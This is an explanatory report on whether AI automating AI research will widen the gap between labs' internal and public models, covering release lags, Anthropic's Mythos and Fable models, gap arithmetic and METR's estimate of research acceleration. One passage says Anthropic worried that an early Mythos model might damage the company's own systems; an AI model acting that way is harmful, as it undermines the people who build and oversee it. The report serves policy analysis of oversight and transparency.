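# Whether automating AI research will widen the gap between internal and public AI models

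## What internal and public models are

The companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, often use a new model themselves before they sell it. An internal model is one that the developer's staff or software agents can use but outsiders cannot. A public model is available to any paying customer or ordinary user. The question is whether the gap between the two will widen as AI takes over more of AI research.

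Nearly everything outsiders know about AI comes from public models. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, note that a product on the market generates user reports, researchers' analyses, press coverage and scrutiny from competitors. A model used only inside a company generates none of these, so regulators and the public learn about it when the company chooses to tell them. Yet companies use such models to build the next public ones, so Kwon and Casper describe internal use as "upstream" of what customers eventually see. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, a report on an expert workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, warn that if research accelerates and the gap widens, outsiders will find it harder to help manage the risks, and the leading companies will become more powerful relative to everyone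 else.

People disagree about whether automating AI research will widen the gap between internal and public models. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model able to do AI research may soon be worth more to its developer as a researcher than as a product, so labs will keep a growing number of their best models to themselves. The public would then see ever older or weaker versions of what exists, as happens in the AI 2027 scenario, a forecast written as a story. Others argue that labs have to sell their models to pay for computing power, and that a lab that holds a model back loses customers to a rival that doesn't. Release also brings users and feedback, so they expect new models to keep coming out soon after staff start using them.

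### From training to release

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model's abilities and safety tests, gives enough dates and reasons to follow the model through most of its stages.

The first stage was pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text by training on an enormous amount of it. Anthropic used text from the public internet, public and private datasets, and other models' output. After pretraining, a model mostly continues whatever text it receives, which makes it a poor research assistant. Further training, called post-training, turned the model into an assistant that follows instructions and behaves roughly as Anthropic wants. Anthropic saved copies, called snapshots, during training. It also kept a "helpful only" version, which it used to test what the model could do without safeguards.

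Early signs in training suggested that the model would be very capable, and Anthropic worried that it might damage the company's own systems. For the first time, the company held a 24-hour review of a model's behaviour before opening an early version to wide internal use. Staff got access on 24 February 2026.

Serious research work can start at that point, well before the model is finished. Staff received an early version, so training, testing and daily use overlapped. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that the model was widely used internally "during the later stages of its development".

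Testing showed that Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Because of this, Anthropic announced on 7 April that it would not make the model generally available. It chose a restricted release instead, meaning access only for selected partners, customers or agencies. The partners were organisations that maintain important software, and their terms allowed them to use the model only for cybersecurity. So six weeks after staff first got the model, Anthropic's own researchers could use it to build AI, but the partners could not.

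Public access came with a successor, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026 in two forms, Claude Mythos 5 for vetted partners and Claude Fable 5 for everybody. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair, both forms have the same weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model responds, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the same arrangement for the next model, in September.

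Internal deployment has two definitions because labs can keep using a model for research after they start selling it. Stix and colleagues reserve the term for systems that only the developing organisation can use. Kwon and Casper do the same, and distinguish internal deployment from development, when a system exists but is not yet used for work. Charnock and colleagues instead count any model that does privileged work inside the lab, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure, whether or not the lab also sells it. The broader sense is more useful here, so this report uses "internal deployment" to mean using a model for work inside the company that built it, and "internal model" to mean a model that outsiders cannot use.

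### Three meanings of "gap"

The gap between internal and public models can mean the release lag, which is the time, measured in months, from a model's first serious internal use to its public release. It can also mean the capability gap, which is how much better a lab's best internal model is than its best public one, or the difference in how much those two models speed up AI research.

The delay and the capability gap can move in opposite directions, so tracking only the delay can be misleading. Suppose a lab's internal models improve by one point a month on some test, and the lab releases each model six months after staff begin using it. The public is six points behind. Now suppose that AI research assistants triple the pace to three points a month, while the lab, under pressure from rivals, cuts the delay to four months. The public gets each model two months sooner but is now twelve points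 behind.

The research difference doesn't always match the other two. Fable 5 runs with filters for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model, and frontier AI development. Anthropic uses the last term for work such as building pretraining pipelines, infrastructure that spreads training across many machines, or specialised chips. When a filter triggers in Anthropic's apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic says it filters frontier AI development because it is concerned about speeding up other developers who may lack comparable safeguards.

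Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes early figures from Anthropic, according to which more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no switch to the older model, Opus 4.8, and Fable 5 performed effectively as well as Mythos 5 in those sessions. In June 2026, the capability gap between Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was therefore close to nil for a lawyer or a web designer, but a rival lab that wanted help with a pretraining pipeline faced the full gap between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5.

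Even without filters, the same model will probably do more for research inside the lab than outside it, because of two advantages that benchmark scores for the model alone don't measure. Kwon and Casper point out that an internal system may read the company's private code, launch training runs and call on other internal systems, none of which a customer's chatbot can do. Toner and colleagues note that lab staff know their models' strengths and weaknesses and choose tasks accordingly.

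### Research automation

Research automation is the use of AI to do the work of building better AI. Toner and colleagues count any use that speeds up this work, from help with a few lines of code to a process that AI systems run from end to end. They sort the work by the two main technical jobs at frontier labs. Research engineers write the code for an experiment, watch it for crashes, fix bugs and assemble data. Research scientists propose hypotheses, design experiments, try to explain unexpected results and decide which ideas deserve computing time.

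Writing training code is the easiest part of AI research to measure. Anthropic gives its models a program that trains a small language model and asks them to make it run faster while still passing the same correctness tests. When the company repeated this test in June 2026 on identical processors, Claude Opus 4, a model from 2025, made the program about 4 times faster on average, and Mythos 5 made it about 70 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. These results don't show that research as a whole goes 70 times faster, because the program is small and the models don't have to choose the goal.

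Much of the engineering work is less well defined. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a routine upgrade that began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and very little explanation. Claude tried one setting at a time until it found the obscure debugging option responsible, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix, all in about two hours. Anthropic says such a job normally takes two to three days. AI is also commonly used to make training material. An employee of a frontier lab told the Georgetown workshop that he had used internal AI tools to generate about a thousand practice environments for training future models.

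Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Results were scored on a scale from the weak supervisor's own performance (0%) to the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers (100%). Two human researchers reached about 23% in roughly a week. The agents reached 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing, and they designed every experiment themselves. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule, and the result did not carry over cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

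Choosing the next experiment is the hardest of these tasks to test. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had taken a detour, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked each what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the human had the better idea. It preferred the idea from Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, 51% of the time, and the idea from Mythos Preview, in April 2026, 64% of the time. Because Anthropic selected moments when the human had chosen badly, the figures are better evidence that the models are improving than that they generally choose better than researchers.

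A typical session mixes all of these. In one session that Anthropic recorded with a nearly final version of Mythos 5, a researcher who studies the inner workings of models wanted to try a new way of steering a model's behaviour. Claude read the existing code, built the missing tools, ran the experiment and reported graded results.

### Distillation and computing power

A lab can keep its best model internal and sell a smaller model distilled from it. In distillation, the larger model answers many questions, and the smaller one is trained to reproduce the answers. The smaller model is usually weaker but costs much less to run. A lab could therefore release new public models regularly while keeping the larger model internal. For this reason, Charnock and colleagues want developers to disclose whether their internal and public models are distilled or otherwise adapted versions of one another.

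Rivals can also distil a model if they can query it. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) cites Anthropic's disclosure that the Chinese company MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude in this way. Rivals can't do this on that scale to a model used only inside the company that developed it.

AI labs use their computing power for final training runs, research, and serving customers. A final training run produces a named model, while research includes experiments at various sizes, generating synthetic data, and training models that are never released. Final runs take a smaller share of spending than most people assume. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent roughly $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that only about a tenth of it went to the final runs of released models. The share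 was about 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese companies. The shares of actual computation may differ from these shares of spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do.

Serving customers also takes a lot of computing power. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its computing power about evenly between research and customers in 2025, after giving research the larger share in 2024.

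Research automation blurs this accounting. Inference means running a trained model, though people often use the word to mean only serving customers. It also includes running an agent that writes training code inside the lab, on chips that could otherwise serve customers. Charnock and colleagues would like labs to report, among other figures, how much of their internal inference goes to models doing this kind of work.

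## How far public releases have trailed internal models so far

Where outsiders know both dates, the public got a model, or a successor about as good, roughly two to ten months after the company had it internally. The dates for OpenAI's GPT-4 and o1 come from Buck and Anders's post for the AI safety group Redwood Research, *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, and those for Claude Mythos Preview come from Anthropic. The lags are only roughly comparable because the counts start at different stages of a model's life.

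| Model | Count starts | Count ends | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | End of pretraining, August 2022 | Public release, March 2023 | About 7 months |
| o1 | Its forerunner, Q*, exists by November 2023 | Public release, September 2024 | About 10 months |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Training, early 2024 | Public release, June or October 2024 | 2 to 9 months, depending on the version |
| OpenAI's maths-olympiad model | Gold-medal result, July 2025 | Still unreleased in August 2025 | Not known |
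| Claude Mythos Preview | Wide internal use, 24 February 2026 | Restricted release, 7 April 2026 | 1.4 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Wide internal use, 24 February 2026 | Public release of its successor, Fable 5, 9 June 2026 | 3.5 months |
| Research version of Claude | Result on the Riemann zeta function, 10 August 2026 | Unreleased at that date | Not known |
| OpenAI's "next-generation" model | Navier–Stokes result, 8 September 2026 | Unreleased at that date | Not known |

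### GPT-4, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet

The seven months before GPT-4's public release began when OpenAI finished pretraining it. OpenAI still had to turn the model into an assistant and test it, so staff had a useful version for less than seven months. But people inside the company could already see that the model was more intelligent than outsiders had reason to expect.

The count for o1 starts even earlier in development. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 to reason at length in writing before it answered, and the model was much better than its predecessors in some areas. Buck and Anders start from November 2023 because a project called Q*, which they treat as the same work, existed by then. But a research project isn't a model that staff can use, and Q* may have begun before it was first reported. Ten months is a fair guess at how long OpenAI kept the method to itself, but it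 is weak evidence of how long a finished o1 waited for release. Buck heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed its competitors already knew the method.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that the company had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months earlier. Anthropic had released two versions under that name, in June and October 2024, and it is unclear which he meant. The public waited two to five months after training if he meant the June version, or six to nine months if he meant the October one. "Training" could also mean pretraining alone or everything up to the finished assistant.

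### Claude Mythos Preview and its successors

Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for fifteen weeks before the public could use anything comparable. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, called it the first model since GPT-2 that a developer had at first kept from the public altogether. OpenAI held back GPT-2 because it didn't know what effects a good text generator might have, while Anthropic had a more specific reason, the risk of cyberattacks.

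The gap was unusually wide during those fifteen weeks. Anthropic describes Mythos Preview as a larger jump than most of its earlier releases, and its best model before that was Claude Opus 4.6. Customers received some improvements in the meantime, and by June they had Opus 4.8. The number of partner organisations also grew, reaching about 200 in more than 15 countries by early June, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude 'Fable 5' Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners*.

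On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5, which for most purposes gave the public a model as capable as Mythos Preview. In *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic told its partners to expect Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to be comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger. Mythos 5 also cost less than half as much to use as Mythos Preview. Anthropic says it spent the months after April strengthening its safeguards against misuse. The lower price suggests that it may also have needed the time to make the model cheap enough to sell widely.

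Three days later, the public lost access again. The US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned on 1 July. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, also confirmed that the controls had been lifted (Fortune, 2026). The lag is a little over four months if it is counted to 1 July instead of 9 June.

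The wait was longer for cybersecurity work, which Fable 5's filters pass to Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, still blocks much offensive work, but Anthropic lets every customer use it to look for vulnerabilities in source code. The public therefore got a Mythos-class model for that task just over six months after Anthropic's staff did. The public still has no Mythos-class model for writing working attacks.

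Anthropic released the next public version on 9 November, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Before the release, its engineers had used the model for software migrations that the company says would otherwise have been infeasible. The three Fable releases came twelve and then ten weeks apart, but these intervals don't show how long staff had each model before the public did. A lab that develops several models at once could release one every ten weeks, each six months after its staff began using it.

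### How far ahead insiders are

Besides giving dates for past models, Buck and Anders estimate how much sooner people inside a lab learn things. Buck, who narrates the post, compares the private information he would get from a job at a frontier lab with a crystal ball that told him everything he would otherwise know some number of months from now. His median guess is that the two would be equally useful for making AI go well if the crystal ball looked 2.5 months ahead.

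He reached the figure by judgement, looking at three areas. He thinks the most valuable private information concerns safety: how labs train their models to behave well, what goes wrong, and whether the people in charge are likely to make good decisions under pressure. He puts less value on early knowledge of what new models can do, and the least on secrets about algorithms and model design, partly because open-weight models, which anyone can download, aren't far behind.

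The estimate depends on how much an outsider already knows. Buck often talks to lab researchers and hears many rumours, so he would learn less from working at a lab than most people would. A regulator or journalist without those contacts would presumably be further behind. Lab employees also learn mainly about their own company, and not everything about it. The lab staff Buck asked gave a similar median, but he doesn't say how many he asked, and he would like someone to run a proper survey.

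Buck and Anders think labs now release models fairly soon after training and testing them, mainly because of competition. OpenAI could hold GPT-4 back for seven months when its lead was large, but they doubt it could wait that long now. They expect insiders' advantage to shrink further in the near term, but say it could grow again if one company pulls clearly ahead because its own AI is speeding up its research.

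Mythos Preview fits their account only in part. They note that Anthropic published test results about a month after staff got the model, though the company's own dates make it six weeks. Outsiders therefore learned what the model could do after six weeks, but most of them couldn't use anything like it for another nine weeks. Buck deliberately limits his estimate to information and leaves out the benefit of doing research with the newest models. The 2.5-month figure therefore omits the advantage that matters most if the worry is that labs will pull ahead by using their own models.

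Even a short lead can matter a lot. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Claude finished a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, around 16 November 2026. According to Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026), he asked Amodei whether he could announce it, because the company was about to list its shares. The proof was made public on 20 November. A week earlier, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected a proof in about 2035, according to Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Anyone at Anthropic who heard the news early was only days ahead of the public, but it would have greatly changed their view of AI progress.

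### Unreleased research models

Acharya and Delaney, in *The Hidden AI Frontier*, take nearly the opposite view to Buck and Anders. They argue that labs increasingly keep internal systems that are considerably ahead of anything the public can use. Their example is an OpenAI model that reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad problems in the summer of 2025. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in early August, the olympiad model was still months from release. One case can't establish that hidden models are becoming more common, but it does show that a lab can launch its main product while a model that is better at some task remains internal.

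OpenAI also had a newer model in use internally when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reported the release of Astra, which OpenAI credited with solving or substantially advancing several decades-old problems in mathematics and computer science. That same week, OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and carries a million-dollar prize. Smithsonian Magazine reports that a group of agents running on a "next-generation" OpenAI model produced the proof, and the programmer Simon Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) described that model as unreleased. It is harder to judge how much better that model was than Astra, partly because the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster disputes the credit for the result, though OpenAI denies wrongdoing.

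Anthropic had disclosed a similar case a month earlier. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the interesting points where a certain function equals zero lie on a single line. Mathematicians had proved only that at least a certain fraction of them do. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes how a staff member asked an unreleased research version of Claude to try for a full proof. It failed, but it raised that minimum fraction. Three weeks later Anthropic released Fable 5.1, which it said was better at original mathematical reasoning. If the research version was an early form of Fable 5.1, the public got it within weeks of hearing about it, but the wait may have been much longer if it was a separate model.

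The full proof in November is weaker evidence of a gap than it first appears. The result is sound. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran four machine checks on all 175,187 files of the proof and found no errors. But *Anthropic researcher says AI chatbot Claude solved math's greatest riddle* (Associated Press and The Straits Times, 2026) credits only "Claude", without naming a version. Mowshowitz dates the work from 6 October to 16 November. Fable 5.1 was on sale throughout that period, and Fable 5.2 was also on sale for the last week. Alpöge may have used an internal model far ahead of both, or one that any customer could have paid for.

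It is also hard to infer a capability gap from results like these because they depend partly on expertise and effort. Alpöge is an accomplished mathematician who steered Claude towards the right setting before it outpaced him, and their work ran to more than 250,000 pages. A public model with the same guidance and computing power might have come close. A model that excels at proofs may also be too slow or expensive to sell, or no better than the public one at writing contracts. Axios made a broader comparison in November 2026, reporting that Anthropic and OpenAI both hold models far more powerful than their public ones, but a news report of that kind can't establish how long public releases lag behind internal models.

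### Whether the delays are getting shorter

At face value, the lags have fallen by half or more, from seven months for GPT-4 and ten for o1 to three and a half for the abilities of Mythos Preview. Some of that fall comes from counting GPT-4's lag from the end of pretraining but Mythos Preview's from a later point, when staff had a working assistant. For the lag to match GPT-4's seven months when counted from the end of pretraining, Anthropic would have had to finish pretraining Mythos Preview by about 9 November 2025, three and a half months before it opened the model to staff. That would be a long interval given that staff got an early version, so the lag probably did shrink, but by less than half.

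The choice of cases also exaggerates the fall in delays. Buck and Anders picked GPT-4 and o1 because they were big secrets, so the list for those years overrepresents long delays. The list for recent years tends to miss them, because nobody can measure a delay until the model is released. If a lab's staff began using a model in March 2026 and the company releases it in March 2027, a list drawn up in December 2026 can't include that twelve-month delay, though it could include an equally long one that began in 2022. A model that the lab never releases won't appear at all unless the company chooses to mention it, which it is most likely to do when the model has achieved something impressive.

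The record therefore moderately supports the view that competition has shortened the wait for ordinary commercial models since 2023. It doesn't show delays growing in 2026, despite signs that research was speeding up. When Anthropic delayed access that year, the stated reasons were the risk of cyberattacks and a government order. No lab has said that it held back a model because the model was more valuable for doing research than as a product. The unreleased mathematics models could still change these conclusions, depending on how long staff had been using them before the announcements and how soon customers get something as good.

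## Why faster research widens the gap even if the delay stays the same

A participant in an online forum exchange about internal deployment pointed out that faster research can widen the capability gap even if the release lag stays the same. Buck and Anders make a similar point about information, warning that far more can happen in two months when progress is fast. An outside researcher who is two months behind might then find that much of their work no longer matters.

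### The basic arithmetic

We can measure the gap in old-pace months. An old-pace month is the progress a lab made in an average month before AI did much of its research, so the unit stays the same size as research speeds up. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, similarly defined a threefold acceleration as a year's worth of progress at the 2018–2024 pace happening every four months. It measured progress in "effective compute", which is how many times more computing power a team would have needed to match a newer model using the older model's algorithms.

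Call the research speed-up m and the release lag L, in months. If the public model is as good as the internal model was L months ago, the gap is whatever the lab has achieved since then:

gap = m × L

Suppose a lab's public models lag its internal models by two months. That gap equals two months of progress at the old speed of research, but four months if research runs twice as fast and 20 months if it runs ten times as fast. To keep the gap at two months of old-speed progress, the lab would have to cut the lag to one month at double speed and to six days at ten times the speed. The figures here and in the other worked examples below are illustrative.

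Anthropic's recent record looks something like the middle case. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) put the company's speed-up at about twofold. Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, used a chart from that assessment to compare Anthropic's internal and public models day by day from late February to late September 2026. The average gap was about 5 points on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. The forum user dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, puts the recent trend on the same chart at 29 points a year. Five points is about two months of progress at that rate, or four at the old one.

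If research doubles its pace and the lag stays at two months, public models also start to improve twice as fast, two months later. Customers then get better models than they would otherwise have had, even though those models are further behind the ones the lab's own staff use. People who follow only public models also notice the acceleration late. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement), quotes Peter Wildeford's observation that the current acceleration is visible only in data that include internal models.

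### Which speed-up to use

The m in the formula is the speed-up in AI progress as a whole, which is much smaller than the speed-up in researchers' own work. Capabilities improve through better algorithms and more computing power for training. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that if only the algorithms are improving faster than before, they have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double.

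Better algorithms in turn depend on both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally and that computing power stays fixed. Labour then has to speed up by the square of the gain in algorithms, which she puts at roughly four to nine times after allowing for uncertainty. She raises this to perhaps ten times because the easiest discoveries are made first. So a lab whose researchers work ten times faster may be making progress only twice as fast. With a two-month lag, its gap would then be four months of progress at the old pace, rather than the 20 months implied by the tenfold speedup in labour.

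Forecasts of faster algorithmic progress need a similar conversion. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario, describes a lab that makes as much progress on algorithms in one week with AI as it would in 1.5 weeks without. It estimates that algorithms account for only about half of AI progress, so if computing power grows as before, overall progress is about 1.25 times as fast. A two-month lag then equals 2.5 months of progress at the old pace, rather than the three months it would equal if all progress sped up 1.5 times.

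Coding speed is an even more misleading measure of how fast algorithms improve. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) imagine an AI that makes research coding about 100 times faster. They expect that algorithms would then improve only about five times faster, because researchers would still have to wait for experiments to run, interpret the results and decide what to try next.

### The time between releases

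The basic formula describes a lab that updates its public model continuously. Most labs release a new model every few months, and the public model falls further behind between releases. If a lab releases a model every R months, the gap is m × L just after a release and m × (L + R) just before the next one.

Anthropic's last three Fable models came out about two and a half months apart. With that interval and a two-month lag, the gap would range from 2 to 4.5 months of progress at the old research speed. If research ran twice as fast, the gap would range from 4 to 9 months of progress, measured at the old pace. To keep the gap in its original range, the lab would have to halve both the lag and the interval.

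Releasing models more often narrows the gap only up to a point. Segreto finds in *The Release Clock* that the intervals between flagship models have shortened since GPT-4. But if research ran at double speed and each model was two months old at release, even a lab that released a model every day would have a constant gap of four months of progress at the old pace.

### When the speed-up keeps growing

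If the lag is fixed, the gap keeps widening only while research keeps accelerating, so a single rise in research speed widens it only once. For example, if a lab has a two-month lag and its research doubles in pace and stays there, the gap grows over the next two months from two to four months of progress, measured at the old pace, and then stops growing.

When research is accelerating, its speed changes during the lag, so multiplying today's speed by L gives slightly too high a figure. The gap is instead the sum of m over the past L months, or, in calculus terms, the integral of m over that period. Suppose m doubles every six months and the lag stays at two months. The gap is then

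m × (6 / ln 2) × (1 − 2^(−2/6)), or about 1.79 × m,

where m is the current speed-up. The table shows the first year, with a release every 2.5 months.

| Months from start | Speed-up | Gap just after a release (old-pace months) | Gap just before the next release (old-pace months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.8 | 3.5 |
| 6 | 2 | 3.6 | 7.0 |
| 12 | 4 | 7.1 | 14.0 |

The first row is below two because the calculation assumes that research was already accelerating, so it was a little slower two months earlier. To keep the gap after each release at 1.8 all year, the lab would have to cut its lag from two months to two weeks.

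Forethought, a research organisation, points out that AI helping to build better AI produces accelerating progress only if each doubling takes less time than the one before, even though it is twice as large a gain. Cotra explains that this can be difficult because each new improvement takes more work to find, so AI has to contribute more and more just to keep research at its new speed. If AI's contribution stopped growing, research would slow down and the gap would shrink again.

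In a separate analysis, Forethought finds that AI software is probably improving fast enough to outpace these diminishing returns, though it sees a fixed supply of computing power as a major obstacle. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. If that forecast is right, the speed-up is likely to keep growing, and the table could understate how quickly the gap widens.

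### Limits, jumps and uneven progress

Very large speed-ups may not last long enough to produce the gaps the formula implies. Kokotajlo and Lifland forecast that the most advanced AI would improve algorithms 2,000 times faster than people could alone. At that rate, a two-month lag would equal more than 300 years of human research. But their multiplier compares AI with people working on the same remaining problems, which may be much harder than the ones people solved in the baseline period.

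The AI Futures Project gives an example in which the cost of training a model as good as GPT-4 has been halving every year. If research became 100 times faster, the cost would halve every 3.65 days, but perhaps only five to ten times before research hit a limit. The lab would therefore make five to ten years of progress in about 18 to 37 days. With a two-month lag, the public would see none of this progress until the lab had finished, so the gap would briefly reach the full five to ten years. The public would then catch up completely within weeks.

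A one-off jump in capability also widens the gap only temporarily. Suppose a lab trains a much larger model that is worth four old-pace months of progress, while its other research continues at the old pace. With a two-month lag, the gap rises from two old-pace months to six, then falls back to two when the public gets the model two months later. dprkay thinks Anthropic's scores could reflect a jump with the Mythos models followed by progress about 1.63 times as fast as before. In that case, a two-month lag would leave a lasting gap of about 3.3 old-pace months, compared with 4 if research were twice as fast as before.

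The speed-up also varies between skills, so the same lag can produce a different gap in each. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration on three of its four measures of AI capability, including its general index and a mathematics index. If AI starts improving four times faster at writing training code but keeps improving at the old pace at legal drafting, a two-month lag leaves the public behind by eight months of old-pace progress in writing training code and two months in legal drafting.

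The gap between open-weight models and the best closed models varies by skill. Since January 2026, open-weight models have trailed by an average of four months, or 8 points, on Epoch AI's general index. In cybersecurity they trail by six to seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

The formula also assumes that the public model is an older internal one, which may not be true. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, one of whom expected labs to keep their largest models to themselves and sell cheaper ones distilled from them. The public would then be behind even if the lab released the smaller model on the day it finished the larger one.

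Anthropic's scores may show a small gap of this kind. dprkay found two dates when the company had an internal and a public model of the same age, and the models' scores differed by 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at the current pace. A shortfall like this adds to m × L, but faster research doesn't necessarily make it larger.

Even a large gap may not matter much to someone whose work the public model already does well. SemiAnalysis combined four benchmarks from the early years of chatbots into one score, on which GPT-3.5 Turbo got 75.7 and the open model Llama-2-70B got 39.9. By December 2024, GPT-4o scored 95.5 and the open model DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1. Anyone whose needs resembled those tests had little reason to prefer one of the newer models over the other. But a rival lab that wants help with AI research can probably use any improvement.

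### Whether automation also shortens the lag

The most important assumption is that the lag stays the same while research speeds up. AI agents that write training code can also run safety tests, fix bugs and prepare a model for customers. If they sped up all the work of releasing a model as much as they sped up research, the gap wouldn't widen. For example, if both went twice as fast, a two-month lag would shrink to one month, and research would advance as far in that month as it used to in two.

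But some of the lag doesn't depend on how fast the lab works. Export controls kept Fable 5 off the market for nearly three weeks in June 2026, and faster agents at Anthropic would not have changed that. Outside testers and partner companies also work to their own schedules.

Suppose one month of a two-month lag is work that AI can speed up and the other month is fixed. If AI makes both research and release work twice as fast, the lag falls to a month and a half, but the gap grows to three months of progress at the old pace. If AI makes both ten times as fast, the lag falls to 1.1 months, but the gap grows to 11 months of progress at the old pace, because research now produces ten times as much progress during the fixed month.

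A law could cut the lag directly. Brinton would let labs use only publicly released models for their own research. *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (Patel, 2026) goes further and proposes that a model be publicly available for at least 90 days before a lab can use it to build a successor. Customers would then get each model at least 90 days before the lab could use it for that purpose, and the wait would probably slow research too. But a lab could still have a newer, better model that it had trained but not yet released.

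## How much AI is already speeding up AI research

Anthropic's models are probably improving about twice as fast as they did before late 2025, and AI is probably the main reason. METR reached that conclusion in the assessment it published on 5 November 2026, after eleven weeks inside the company. The estimate is very uncertain, though, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence for it. If the release lag stays the same, a doubling in pace doubles the capability gap between internal and public models.

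### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's team, equal to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen staff interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

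Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR used Anthropic's scores for the unreleased models and neither requested nor received access to the models themselves. Anthropic also told METR when most employees got access to each model. Using launch dates instead would have put some models months too late on the timeline and left out any that Anthropic never released.

Most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A well-specified task has a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. METR said that a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it.

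The main published evidence is the trend in Anthropic's AECI scores. The explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes the method, which puts models and benchmarks on one scale so that a model's score can be estimated even if it has taken only some of the tests. Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few tests link AECI to the public index, so a point on AECI isn't the same as a point on Epoch's scale. To look for acceleration, analysts fit one straight line to the earlier scores and another to the later ones, then divide the later slope by the earlier slope.

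METR estimated that Anthropic's progress was 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1, which is almost no acceleration, to 2.9. The result depends heavily on the assumed spread of task difficulty, and Brinsa notes that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. This uncertainty grows as Anthropic's models approach full marks on its benchmarks, because fewer questions are left to distinguish the newest models.

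The estimate also fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were understated or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Anthropic may also have had an unusually slow stretch before late 2025, which would make its later pace look faster.

The newest internal models strengthen the case for a lasting change. Mowshowitz thinks they show that the Mythos models were not just a single jump, and notes that they raised the estimate to 1.9, from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic system card.

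### How much of the acceleration AI causes

AI progress can speed up without AI doing the research. Epoch AI found that progress on its public index sped up by 90% in April 2024, roughly when labs turned to reasoning models and put more effort into reinforcement learning. Claude wrote only a few per cent of Anthropic's code in early 2025, so AI labour can hardly explain the 2024 acceleration. A new training method could also have caused some of the latest acceleration.

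METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but guesses that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Taken literally, 80% of a doubling means AI alone makes progress about 1.8 times as fast.

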